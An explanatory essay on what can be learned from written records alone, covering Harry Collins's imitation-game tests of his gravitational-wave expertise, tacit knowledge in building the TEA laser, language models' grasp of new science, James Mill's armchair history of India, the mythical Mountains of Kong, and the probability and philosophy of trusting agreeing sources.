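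*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests of what Collins had learned. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine other specialists read both sets of answers without names and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

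Some later accounts get this result wrong. According to *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?*, seven of the nine picked Collins, and according to *Faking versus making*, all but one did. A reader who compared the two would still need Collins's own report to learn that both are wrong.

Nine judges is also a small sample. Even if 28% of such specialists could have spotted Collins, the chance that none of nine would do so is about 5% (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). All nine read the same seven pairs of answers, so weak answers from the one physicist could have misled them all.

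The rules helped Collins too. He and Robert Evans, another Cardiff sociologist who worked on the tests, explain in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) that they banned mathematical questions, avoided personal ones and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The physicist Chad Orzel pointed out in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (2006) that the questions were qualitative. That is a real limitation, since calculation is a large part of what physicists learn to do, though Collins had never claimed to be able to calculate.

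### Marks out of 32

By 2015 Collins had for some time been going to only about one meeting a year, and he suspected his knowledge had faded. A Cardiff physicist wrote eight new questions for a second test. One was how a detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if its laser became ten times more powerful, assuming the mirrors could withstand it.

These detectors send laser light down two long arms and compare the beams that return, because a passing wave very slightly changes the arms' lengths. Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies at random. If *N* photons arrive on average, the variation is about √*N*, or 1/√*N* of the total. Ten times the power makes this noise about 3.2 times smaller relative to the signal (√10 ≈ 3.2), which helps at high frequencies. But photons also push on the mirrors, and the random part of that push becomes about 3.2 times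 larger. This makes the detector worse at low frequencies, where the pushing matters most. Collins could have learned all this by talking with physicists, without working on a detector, but he could also have learned it from a textbook.

This time the questions were answered by Collins, three specialists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the specialists' department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers saw all the answers in random order and scored each from one to four, for a maximum total of 32.

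| Whose answers | Marks from four other specialists | Marks from two social scientists new to the subject | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists placed Collins close to their colleagues and well above the other physicists. Social scientists new to the subject could hardly tell anybody apart. Two physicists from another university later marked the answers, and one gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19. Collins found this puzzling and wondered whether his style had given him away.

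The other physicists come closest in this test to people who had learned from records. The one who did best had relied on seminars, popular articles and papers read for review committees. But none had set out to read everything about gravitational waves, so the test can't show how well a thorough reader would have done without conversation.

Collins gave his own answers the highest marks, though he recognised only two of them as his. He was sure the specialists had all wrongly answered a question about why a future detector should be underground. He thought the main reason was to escape the shifting gravitational pull of moving air, which had been the accepted view ten years earlier. Physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem. Collins blames his mistake on his reduced contact with the community. Yet he documents the change with two published articles,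 from 2000 and 2011, so someone who had kept up with the journals might also have noticed it.

### From beer mats to the laboratory

In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans arrange knowledge of a specialism on a scale. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a page of notes on the book, gives these levels:

1. Beer-mat knowledge is a fact or slogan short enough to print on a beer mat. Knowing how a bishop moves doesn't make somebody a chess player.
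2. Popular understanding comes from magazines and popular books. It goes deeper, but is suitable only for settled science.
3. Primary source knowledge comes from reading the specialists' own papers. The reader may still not know what matters to the field.
4. Interactional expertise is fluency in the specialists' language, which people gain by talking with them. Someone who has it may understand the work without being able to do it.
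5. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work.

The spaceship reader's knowledge of forests is at the third level and would stay there however large the library became. Collins and Evans place the main divide between reading and talking, whereas others had placed it between talking and doing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, argued that computers would not be intelligent without bodies that could move about and experience the world as people do.

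Collins and Evans reply that a community and its individual members have different needs. A community of lions would have no word for chairs, because lions don't sit on them. But if a lion cub could learn to talk, people could bring it up to talk about chairs as they do, even though it could never use one. From this they derive the strong interactional hypothesis, which is that someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle do as well as they do in any test that involves only language. They call this a bold conjecture and admit that they didn't really believe it when they began testing it. The hypothesis is hard to test, because someone who fails may not have had enough conversation, and someone who passes may have learned from more than conversation, as Collins, for example, had spent years visiting laboratories.

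Collins's fluency is clearer from an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of the American detector project LIGO, than from the marks. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed. The wave signal is the change in an arm's length divided by that length, so the same noise in a 4-kilometre arm would matter 100 times less. Collins asked whether the prototype had used the same optical arrangement as the large detectors would. Barish said it had not and agreed that a new arrangement could bring new noise, though he regarded that as a matter of engineering. Collins was drawing on the views of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, but he used them to find a gap in an argument as he heard it, which takes more than repeating facts.

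Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014), finds the distinction between the top two levels useful, but inconsistent and needlessly vague in places. Collins and Evans reply that Goddiksen treats classroom learning as if it could replace years among researchers, when it teaches only the language used in classrooms.

### The paper that nobody read

Collins and Evans rank conversation above reading because a paper doesn't show whether specialists take it seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking gravitational waves he claimed to have found years earlier to bursts of gamma rays. Collins read it, asked others in the field what they made of it, and found that none of them had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so far that specialists ignored him. To an outsider, the paper looked as if it might deserve a Nobel prize. In 2015 it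 passed the automatic screening that the main physics preprint server uses to flag doubtful submissions.

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe a similar case. Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard detector design. One praised its clear figures and professional style, but none planned to follow it up. They had never heard of the author, who had achieved little, or of the journal, whose contributors mostly cited one another. The paper also read like a typical cranky attack on relativity.

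A complete library would hold clues to several of these reasons. A reader could look up the author's record, see who cited whom and, in Weber's case, find the earlier papers that disputed his claims. Over time the reader would also see that nobody took up the 1996 paper. But researchers rarely cite most published papers, so a lack of citations alone proves little, and nobody has had time to respond to a paper on the day it appears. Reading may therefore lead to many of the same judgements as conversation, only later. Collins and Thorne object that relying on citation counts would mean dismissing every truly new idea at the start. Specialists also risk dismissing new ideas, and one of the physicists who declined to study the professor's paper said he knew he might be missing "an unknown Einstein".

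Even written conversation is hard to judge if you don't know the writers. When physicists detected gravitational waves in September 2015, Collins saved 104 of their emails from two early days of discussion. The emails came from 45 people. He roughly knew 20 of them, and a few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. He could follow the physics but often couldn't tell how seriously to take the sender.

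### Passing as colour-sighted

Collins, Evans and two colleagues had already tried the same kind of test on other groups. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden people, one from the judge's own group and one pretending to be. In one game, colour-blind people posed as colour-sighted, and judges couldn't tell them apart from people with normal colour vision, as Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) recounts. In another, people without perfect pitch (the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison) pretended to have it, and judges who did have it could tell the difference.

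*Experiments with interactional expertise*, the report on these games, attributes the contrast to how much each group had heard the other talk. Colour-blind people grow up among people who constantly discuss colours, but perfect pitch is rare, so most people seldom hear anyone describe what having it is like. Similarly, blind people are much better at passing as sighted than sighted people are at passing as blind.

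This explanation fits the results well, but the games have weaknesses as measurements. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) points out that judges in the earlier game with blind people wrote their own questions, some of which were probably harder than others. Some people also played several roles, yet the analysis treated their results as independent. In the modified game, blind and sighted people described crossing a street, once as themselves and once as a member of the other group, and judges assessed the descriptions one at a time. The study also found evidence that people can pick up a group's tacit knowledge by spending time in it.

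Cardiff's later project scored the games with an identification ratio, the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of judges. A ratio of 1 means every judge was right, and guessing gives 0 on average. For Collins's first test it is (0 − 2)/9, or about −0.22. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016) describes plans for many repeat runs to find out how large a sample would give stable ratios.

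The choice of questions matters as much as their number. A judge who asked whether hippos have fur would have identified half of the blind adults in Kim and colleagues' study, but few sighted people would think to ask. The games also measure only how well somebody talks, not recognition or practical skill, so a colour-blind person who fools every judge may still be unable to sort red cards from green ones.

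### A laser built with banister rail

Collins's doubts about written sources go back to *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed the spread of a new gas laser among physicists who needed to make it work. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. At ordinary pressure, electricity passing through gas tends to form an arc, a single bright spark, instead of exciting the gas evenly. The TEA laser avoided this with pulses too short for an arc to form.

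In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to, and he later visited five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded after the Canadians did so had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. People twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

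Collins and Thorne explain one of the difficulties. A circuit diagram showed a line between a capacitor, a device that stores charge, and the laser's upper electrode. The capacitor was as heavy as a car battery, so anyone working from the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The laser failed because this made the connecting lead too long. A longer lead has more inductance, which resists sudden changes in current. The pulse length grows with the square root of the inductance, so quadrupling the inductance doubles the pulse length and gives an arc more time to form. Groups with a working laser kept the lead short by mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, and a visitor could copy the frame without knowing why it mattered.

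This is an example of tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words and sometimes without realising that they have it. Physicists later wrote down the importance of short leads, so this knowledge was tacit only for a time. Collins thinks other kinds may be impossible to write down in full. A teacher can explain in a week how to solve simple equations, but could never finish listing the rules for using the letter *x*. Pupils must already know, for example, that *x* in chalk means the same as *x* in print, and that it may stand for a different number in the next problem.

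The laser study is weaker evidence for this second kind. Some physicists held back details from rivals, and the early articles were meant mainly to establish who had been first, so the study shows only that those particular records were not enough. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned its authors to check that the measurements had to be so exact.

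The hardest part was often knowing which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be made very precisely. Another laboratory found them impossible to make. Two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly into shape and the other, in America, with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Blind people don't learn the colour of elephants because speakers leave out what everybody knows. The laser's builders left out things they didn't yet know were important, and a reader can't correct for that by learning how people write. But the Canadians who built the first one had nobody to ask either. They worked by trial and error, so people can learn from experiments some of what they would otherwise learn from conversation.

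### Language models and unwritten science

Collins and Thorne apply the same reasoning to language models. New scientific ideas start mainly in conversation within small groups, then appear in papers, and become settled knowledge only after specialists have argued over them. Since models learn mostly from writing, Collins and Thorne expect them to be reliable on settled questions and unreliable on new ones. For example, a model trained on the laser literature of 1970 would have had the circuit diagram but no information about the frame.

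Collins and Thorne don't think this has to be permanent. Models now handle speech, and the two can imagine one spending years among physicists, as Collins did. It would still lack a general training in physics, but Collins lacked that too. Some of the conversation is already in writing. A model with a research group's whole email archive might learn whose arguments usually held up, which is much of what Collins lost when he stopped meeting the physicists.

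To test how models handle something new, Collins and Thorne altered the Monty Hall problem in April 2025. In the original, a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. The first box has a 1/3 chance of holding the car, so the remaining box has a 2/3 chance, and the contestant should swap. The new version was the same except that the players were survivors of an apocalypse.

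All 20 models advised swapping. Fourteen people also replied after an explanation of the original puzzle. Collins and Thorne discarded four of their replies as unsuitable. The other ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat. In that case the contestant should keep the first box, which has a 2/3 chance of holding a goat. One person improved on this by asking for the opened box, which visibly held a goat. The people weren't better at the mathematics, since two of the ten wrongly put the odds at 50:50.

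Collins and Thorne conclude that the models were following what people had written about the old puzzle. They predict that models will soon handle the new one, because people will discuss it online or developers will add the answer by hand. But models might also improve because they reason better, and success on a published puzzle wouldn't show which explanation was right. A more informative test would use a new puzzle for each generation of models and keep it unpublished until then. If models did steadily better on those puzzles, the improvement couldn't be explained by what people had written about them.

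*More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds and attributes them mainly to the sources of the models' information.

Other philosophers define tacit knowledge differently and reach a different answer. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) contrasts Collins and Thorne with Budding, who argued in 2025 that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. On Davies's definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal state produces all the behaviour that the rule describes. For example, a program that forms "walked", "jumped" and "talked" tacitly knows the rule about adding "-ed" if the same internal state produces all three words, but not if it looks up each one separately. Budding's claim is about what happens inside a model, while Collins and Thorne's is about what a community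 knows and who can learn it, so both could be right.

A current model would very probably do well on the question about laser power, because the answer is in textbooks. Collins and Thorne, who accept that models are good at settled science, would expect this. A harder test would be to give a model a batch of gravitational-wave papers on the day they came out, ask it which ones specialists would ignore, and compare its answers with the specialists' own.

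## Historians and mapmakers who never went

Collins could ask physicists which papers to ignore, but someone reading about a distant country or a past century often has nobody to ask. James Mill, a Scottish philosopher and economist, spent twelve years on *The History of British India*, published in 1817. He had never been to India and knew little or nothing of its languages. He wanted to separate the true from the false in existing books, so his work is a good test of whether someone who has only records can find the errors in them.

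### A judge who saw nothing

James Mill expected readers to object that he had never been to India, and he answered them in a preface that the Online Library of Liberty reprints as *James Mill on Writing his Critical History of India*. He argued that even in a lifetime one observer can see only a small part of a country as large as India, so anyone who wants to describe the whole must combine many people's reports. Mill thought people were more likely to learn to weigh evidence in Europe than in India, where collecting facts and learning languages took up their time. He compared the historian to a judge who saw none of what happened but hears from witnesses who each saw a different part, some of whom contradict each other. After comparing their accounts, the judge usually understands what happened better than any of the witnesses.

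Mill also argued that a little firsthand experience can do harm. People remember what they have seen more vividly than what they have heard, so they give it too much weight when they picture the whole country. Hurrying to see more of it makes this worse, because a traveller notices whatever fits the ideas he brought with him. Mill concluded that once everything important is in writing, a qualified man could learn more about India "in one year in his closet in England" than from a lifetime of looking and listening there.

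Much of Mill's argument is sensible. A forester who has spent forty years in one wood may know less about the world's forests than the reader on the spaceship does. Mill also complained that most of what the British in India reported as fact was opinion they had borrowed from each other. He accepted that someone with all the skills available in Europe would do better still after seeing India, but he doubted that anybody had time both to acquire those skills and to go there.

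The comparison with a judge is weaker than it looks, though, because a judge can question the witnesses and send for others. A judge has also usually grown up among similar people and speaks their language. Mill's argument also requires that everything worth knowing about India was already on paper in a language he could read. He wrote that whatever is worth seeing or hearing there "can be expressed in writing", but this doesn't mean anybody had written it.

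### Wilson's footnotes

Horace Hayman Wilson worked for the East India Company in Calcutta for more than twenty years and then became professor of Sanskrit at Oxford. From 1840 he brought out an edition of Mill's *The History of British India* with his corrections in the footnotes. In the preface, he argued that knowing a country helps a historian even with the parts he hasn't seen, because he can tell what a witness had the opportunity to find out and what prejudices the witness probably had. Wilson thought Mill could not do this and usually gave the most weight to the writers who deserved the least.

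One of these was John Bentley, who thought that the Indian books on astronomy were all modern and had been forged to look ancient. Mill admitted that Bentley knew only a moderate amount of mathematics, but cited him anyway. Wilson, who had known Bentley, reported that his Sanskrit was even weaker than his mathematics and that he was obsessed with forgery. Mill could not easily have learned this from print, just as Collins couldn't tell from Weber's paper that physicists had stopped reading Weber.

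Mill even tried to correct a translation from Sanskrit. William Jones, a British judge in Calcutta and a famous Sanskrit scholar, had translated a passage from an ancient Hindu law code in which each element has a quality, such as touch for air and figure for fire. Mill could not believe that Jones would use such odd wording merely to say that people can feel air. He suspected that the original made the absurd claim that air has a sense of touch, and that Jones had disguised it. He also suggested that "figure" should be "sight". But the Sanskrit words refer to what people perceive, such as form or colour, and not to the power of perceiving it. Mill was right that the English was odd, but he explained it by his low opinion of the people who wrote the original.

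Mill made a more serious mistake about whether Indian astronomers had believed that the earth turns. Jones had heard from Indian scholars that their old books contained this idea, along with a theory of gravity. Mill ridiculed Jones for believing the report. He thought the scholars had picked up these ideas from Europeans and then told Jones that their own books contained them. The economist Amartya Sen discussed Mill's response in a 1997 article, part of which Ganesan (1998) copied to a mailing list in a post titled *Prof. Amartya Sen*.

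The report was true, though it was reasonable to be suspicious, because an idea that had travelled from Europe to India and back would have been no evidence about ancient India. Sen (2001) points out in *History & the Enterprise of Knowledge* that the Indian astronomer Aryabhata had proposed in 499 that the earth turns. Alberuni, a mathematician born in Central Asia, described the theory in Arabic in the eleventh century, about 500 years before Copernicus published his, which rules out Mill's explanation. A reader could have found the error by comparing books, but would have needed Arabic, because a full English translation of Alberuni came out only in 1888.

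Mill could have corrected another of his mistakes by looking at an illustrated book. He wrote that it was hard to say how much of what people admired in the great Indian cave temples, such as the one at Elephanta near Bombay, "may be the mere work of nature". He accepted that people had carved the figures, but he had read the explorer Mungo Park's description of natural rocks in West Africa that looked like a ruined abbey, and thought something similar might be true in India. Wilson replied that the columns showed great elegance of design, and listed illustrated books that would prove it to people who had never travelled. At least one of them, a set of engravings of the temples at Ellora, had come out more than ten years before Mill's book.

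### Why Mill went wrong

Later historians have explained Mill's conclusions mainly by what he was trying to prove. Winch writes in *James Mill and India* (1966) that Mill wanted to establish how far the Hindus had advanced on a single scale of civilisation. Scottish philosophers had taught him to fill gaps in the records with what would naturally have happened, on the assumption that human nature is much the same everywhere. He also judged Indian institutions by their usefulness, a standard he shared with his friend Jeremy Bentham. Sen thinks Mill's book reveals as much about imperial Britain as about India. He contrasts Mill with Alberuni, who came to India, mastered Sanskrit and studied Indian works on many subjects.

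Alberuni travelled, learned the language and took Indian science seriously, and Mill did none of these things, so we can't tell how much staying at home contributed to Mill's errors. Going to India was clearly not enough. The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay lived in Calcutta in the 1830s, and wrote there that he had never met an expert who could deny that one shelf of a good European library was worth all the literature of India and Arabia. He admitted that he knew neither Sanskrit nor Arabic. Wilson, for all his criticisms of Mill, conceded that nobody who had served in India was as well qualified as Mill to write its history.

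In 1819, after the book appeared, Mill asked Alexander Walker, an officer who had served in India, for comments on it. Walker sent many pages over three months, arguing among other things that a historian of India needed firsthand knowledge. According to the catalogue entry for the National Library of Scotland's *Detailed textual criticisms, made by Alexander Walker, of the first edition*, Mill seemed to value the comments, but there is no evidence that he used any of them in his second edition.

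Mill's mistakes therefore stayed in print, and the book became the standard text at the college that trained the East India Company's officials. Wilson blamed the book for the harsh attitude of many young administrators. The corrections in his notes had less effect than he hoped. In 1841 a reviewer of *Professor Wilson's Edition of Mill's History of British India* in The Spectator wrote that the notes made little impression beside the text, even where the text was clearly wrong. The reviewer added that some of the notes only replaced Mill's opinions with Wilson's.

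### The Mountains of Kong

Mungo Park also contributed to a much longer-lasting mistake. While exploring the Niger in the 1790s, he saw very distant mountains in what he took to be the kingdom of Kong, in West Africa. James Rennell, who had surveyed Bengal for the East India Company, drew the maps for Park's book. In 1798 he drew a long mountain range across West Africa, well inland. According to the Library of Congress' *Improvements in Geography* (2023), Rennell based his map of North Africa on more than 1,500 years of sources, from the ancient geographer Ptolemy to recent explorers.

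Bassett and Porter (1991), in *'From the Best Authorities'*, trace the Mountains of Kong to Rennell's theory about the Niger. Rennell believed that the river flowed east and ended in the interior, and that the mountains kept it from turning south to the sea. Park may have seen only some isolated hills a little over 200 metres high, and the spot Bassett and Porter suggest for the sighting is roughly 450 kilometres from the town of Kong.

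Rennell's other evidence was poor. He relied on a fourteenth-century Syrian geographer whose notions of Africa were extremely vague. He also took the name "Gonge" on a French map of 1722 for another spelling of Kong, when it probably referred to the Gonja, a different people. Bassett and Porter suspect he also used a source he didn't mention. In 1752 the French geographer Philippe Buache had published a theory that chains of mountains circle the globe, and had drawn one of them across West Africa. If Rennell followed Buache, his range owed as much to a general theory of mountains as to travellers' observations.

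Other mapmakers had been more cautious. Hellström's *A New New World* (2024) describes how European maps of Africa became emptier during the eighteenth century, as rivers, mountains and towns that had been on them for centuries disappeared. In 1729 the French mapmaker d'Anville wrote on a map of the Guinea coast that nothing was known of the land beyond the area he had drawn. Rennell put his mountains in a region Europeans still knew very little about.

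Bassett and Porter found forty maps from 1798 to 1892 that show the range and name it. They did not search every library, so there were probably more. They attribute the range's survival to the authority of maps, since people assume that mapmakers care about accuracy and use scientific methods. Mapmakers encouraged this trust. John Cary described his 1811 map of Africa as "from the latest authorities", and others advertised "the best authorities". Buyers presumably took these phrases as a recommendation, although the phrases also meant that the mapmaker had relied on somebody else's work.

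Travellers who did go to West Africa were slow to correct the mistake. Princeton University Library's *Evolution of the Map of Central, East & West Africa* explains that they believed they were confirming what earlier explorers had seen. Hills are common there, so a traveller who expected to see the Mountains of Kong could easily find something to call by that name. As Mill had warned, hurried travel confirmed what people already believed.

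Some readers at home were more critical. In 1815 the editors of Park's last journal wrote that there appeared to be no doubt about the range, and an anonymous reviewer in the Quarterly Review challenged them. The German geographer Christian Reichard and the Scottish geographer James MacQueen worked out that the Niger flows into the Atlantic on the Guinea coast, years before anybody followed it to the sea in 1830. MacQueen had never been to Africa, though he had questioned enslaved West Africans while managing a plantation in Grenada. So people without firsthand knowledge did find Rennell's mistake about the river, a question on which several kinds of evidence were available. But MacQueen kept the mountains on his map and drew a gap in them for the river.

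Louis-Gustave Binger, a French officer, crossed the region between 1887 and 1889, visited Kong and found no such range. He reported this to the Geographical Society in Paris in December 1889. Binger had not seen everything on his own map either, since he also used information about routes from local people, a practice that Bassett returns to in *Drawing the Line* (2025). Most mapmakers accepted Binger's report within a few years. But according to the website Big Think, the *Oxford Advanced Atlas* of 1928 still gave the mountains' latitude and longitude in its index, although they were no longer on the map, and the mountains appeared again in an American atlas in 1995.

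A careful reader comparing maps could have concluded that nobody had surveyed the mountains, but not that they didn't exist. The length of the range varied from 525 to 3,950 kilometres between maps, and its average position moved about 117 kilometres south between the first half of the century and the second. Independent surveys of a real mountain range would hardly disagree about its length by a factor of more than seven. But Bassett and Porter warn that where a range ends on an old map is partly a matter of judgement, especially when only part of it has a name. Mapmakers also disagreed about the course of the Niger, which was real.

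The artist Albrecht Dürer made a similar mistake. In 1515 an Indian rhinoceros arrived in Lisbon, and Dürer, in Nuremberg, made a woodcut of it from a sketch and a written description. He gave it plates like a suit of armour, scaly legs and a small extra horn on its shoulders. Other artists copied the picture for more than two centuries, usually with the extra horn. Hans Burgkmair of Augsburg made a more accurate woodcut in the same year, without the horn, but only one print of it survives. Someone who compared the two woodcuts would have known that at least one was wrong, but would have chosen the wrong one if they had decided by counting the pictures with and without the horn.

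### How much agreement is worth

Probability theory shows why counting sources can mislead. Suppose a claim has only 1 chance in 100 of being true before anybody reports it, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that a report of it is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by eight. After *n* reports the odds are

8ⁿ : 99

and the probability is 8ⁿ / (8ⁿ + 99). For one report this is 8/107, or about 7%. Copies of the first report add nothing, because a copyist would repeat it whether or not it was true. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which each report is just as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

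| Number of reports that agree | Independent reports | First report and copies of it | Reports equally likely either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 39% | 7% | 1% |
| 3 | 84% | 7% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 7% | 1% |

If all forty maps of the Mountains of Kong went back to Rennell, they counted as one report. Many real sources fall between copying and independence. Suppose an author who investigates properly will report the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false, the same ratio of eight to one, but the second author has a 50% chance of copying the first. The second author then agrees with the first 90% of the time if the claim is true and 55% of the time if it is false. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.6 and raises the probability from 7% to about 12%, instead of the 39% an independent report would give.

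So a reader needs to know which books copied which, and can sometimes find out from the books themselves. Editors of ancient texts look for shared mistakes. If two scribes left out the same line, they probably copied the same faulty manuscript, while two who both wrote it correctly may have used different ones. This works only when the reader can recognise a mistake. When Bassett and Porter traced the mountains back to Rennell, they already knew from Binger that the range was imaginary.

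### When a consistent story is good evidence

In a 1946 book, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that several rather unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable if they independently give the same detailed account. None of them would be convincing alone, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for all of them to invent the same details.

Suppose two people separately answer a question that has 100 possible answers, all equally likely beforehand. Each is right half the time, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 99. They will both be right 25% of the time, but will give the same wrong answer only about 0.25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 99). So when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time, compared with 50% for either person alone.

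Lewis thought each witness must have at least some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour later argued that agreement could be enough without it. In reply, Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that if the witnesses are independent in the usual mathematical sense and each report alone gives no support to the claim, their agreement gives none either. In the example, suppose both people guess, so each is right 1% of the time. They will agree on the right answer 0.01% of the time and on a wrong one 0.99% of the time. An answer they agree on therefore has a 1% chance of being right, the same as before either spoke.

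Erik Olsson reached a similar conclusion and went further in *Against Coherence* (2005). He showed that even when witnesses are independent and somewhat credible, no measure of how well their stories fit together can guarantee that the more coherent set of stories is more likely to be true. Huemer later argued that his own earlier result depends on how one defines independence, so the dispute isn't completely settled.

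This is important for someone who can check books only against other books. If a thousand books in a library agree about forests, their agreement is evidence only if what the authors wrote depended in some way on what forests are like. The reader on the spaceship has good reason to think it did, since people could visit forests and many of the authors had. But the reader can't learn that from the books' agreement alone.

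### Whether to trust a book without checking it

Philosophers disagree about whether people need such reasons before they believe what others tell them. David Hume held that we trust witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces our right to believe testimony to other kinds of evidence, such as observation and inference. Elizabeth Fricker defended a version of it in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She thinks a mature listener should watch each speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, although children have to begin by trusting people.

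The spaceship reader can apply Hume's test to only some of the books. If the plumbing manual and the medical handbook are right whenever the reader checks them, the reader has some reason to trust the rest of the library. But a good record on one subject may not carry over to another. Rennell had made the first roughly correct map of India, so anyone who judged him by that map would have trusted his mountains. Fricker's advice is also harder to follow with a book than with a person, because the reader can't ask the author how they know. The reader can still look for contradictions, or notice that a mountain range is just what its author's theory required.

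Anti-reductionists think that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that children would learn very little without the second tendency. C. A. J. Coady, an Australian philosopher, argued in 1992 that nobody has done the checking that Hume's view requires. Most people believe what they have been told about how babies are born or how blood circulates without having compared many such reports with the facts. If Hume meant the experience of humanity as a whole, each of us knows about most of that experience only from testimony.

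On this view, the reader can start by believing the books on forests, and a European of 1830 was entitled to believe in the Mountains of Kong, though either could be wrong. Trusting by default amounts to assuming that each report makes a claim more likely, which is the condition Huemer's proof requires for agreement to count as evidence. But forty copies of one report aren't forty independent reports, so someone who trusts books by default must still find out where the books' information came from.

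Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher, thinks that both sides make justification depend on only one person, either the speaker or the listener. In *Learning from Words* (2008), she argues that the speaker's statement must be reliable and that the listener must have some positive reason to accept it. One of her examples is a man who finds a book that an alien has dropped in a forest. It seems to be a diary in English, and everything in it happens to be true. But he has no idea whether aliens usually tell the truth in diaries, or whether the words mean what they mean in English. Lackey thinks he would be irrational to believe it.

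The cases of Rennell and Jones each lack one thing Lackey requires. Rennell's readers had good reasons to trust him, but his statement about the mountains was unreliable. Jones's report about the rotating earth was true and came from people who knew the books, but Mill thought he had a reason to reject it. The ship's reader is better off than the man with the diary in Lackey's forest, because people wrote the ship's books in a language the reader already speaks. A reader who knew nothing about human authors or why they write would be much closer to that man's position.

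### A prince who did not believe in frost

A reader who becomes too suspicious will start to reject reports that are true. Hume wrote in 1748 of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thought that the prince reasoned correctly. Nothing in the prince's experience resembled water turning solid, so he needed very strong testimony before he could accept it. John Locke had earlier told a similar story about a king of Siam. A Dutch ambassador told the king that in Holland water sometimes became so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant, and the king decided that he was lying. (Hume had never been to India either, and parts of it have snow every winter.)

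Mill judged evidence much as Hume's prince did. In discussing Indian astronomy, Mill wrote that whatever is "unproved, and out of the known order of nature" deserves "simple rejection". He would have accepted a complete proof but given no weight to an incomplete one. The prince could at least have kept the first report in mind and waited for more. What people regard as the order of nature also depends on where they have lived. To someone living on a ship where water only comes out of pipes, rain might seem as unlikely as ice did to the prince.

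People can also reject a report because it doesn't suit them. Benjamin Anderson, a Liberian explorer, published an account of a journey in 1868–69 to Musardu, a town in the interior. A French officer later called it a fabrication, pointing out that Anderson had placed two towns more than sixty kilometres apart when local people said they were within shouting distance. But Bassett and Porter note that if Anderson's travels were genuine, Liberia would have had a claim to land that France wanted. Even a large error in distance doesn't prove that Anderson invented the journey. A reader with only the two men's books could see that both had something to gain, but would need other evidence to decide between them.

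Suppose the prince thinks the chance that frost exists is one in a million, and that each report is again eight times as likely if frost exists than if it doesn't. One report leaves the chance below one in 100,000, so he is right not to believe it yet. Six independent reports would raise it to about 21%, and a seventh to about 68%. But if he dismissed each report because it wasn't convincing by itself, he still wouldn't believe in frost after all seven.

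## What language models know about colours, places and species

Hume's prince had never seen frost but knew water, whereas a text-only language model has had no experience of either and learns about both by predicting words. A program first cuts a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. At every point in a text, the model gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a book states that a red deer carries its young for about eight months. If the model gives "months" a probability of 0.6 after "eight", the penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. A training program then slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the penalty. If the probability rises to 0.7, the penalty falls to about 0.36. The program repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

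A model can lower the penalty by memorising the sentence about deer, or by learning anything else that helps it predict text, such as which animals are mammals. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a theory of which distinctions a model benefits from keeping. Each possible state of the world makes some texts more likely than others. If the difference between two states doesn't affect any text the model has to predict, the model loses nothing by treating them as the same. For example, it can confuse two rare beetles without penalty if nobody has written anything that would tell them apart. The theory counts people's beliefs as part of the world too. A model trained on the atlases of 1830 would predict them better if it kept track of the Mountains of Kong, a range that mapmakers of the time believed in but that doesn't exist.

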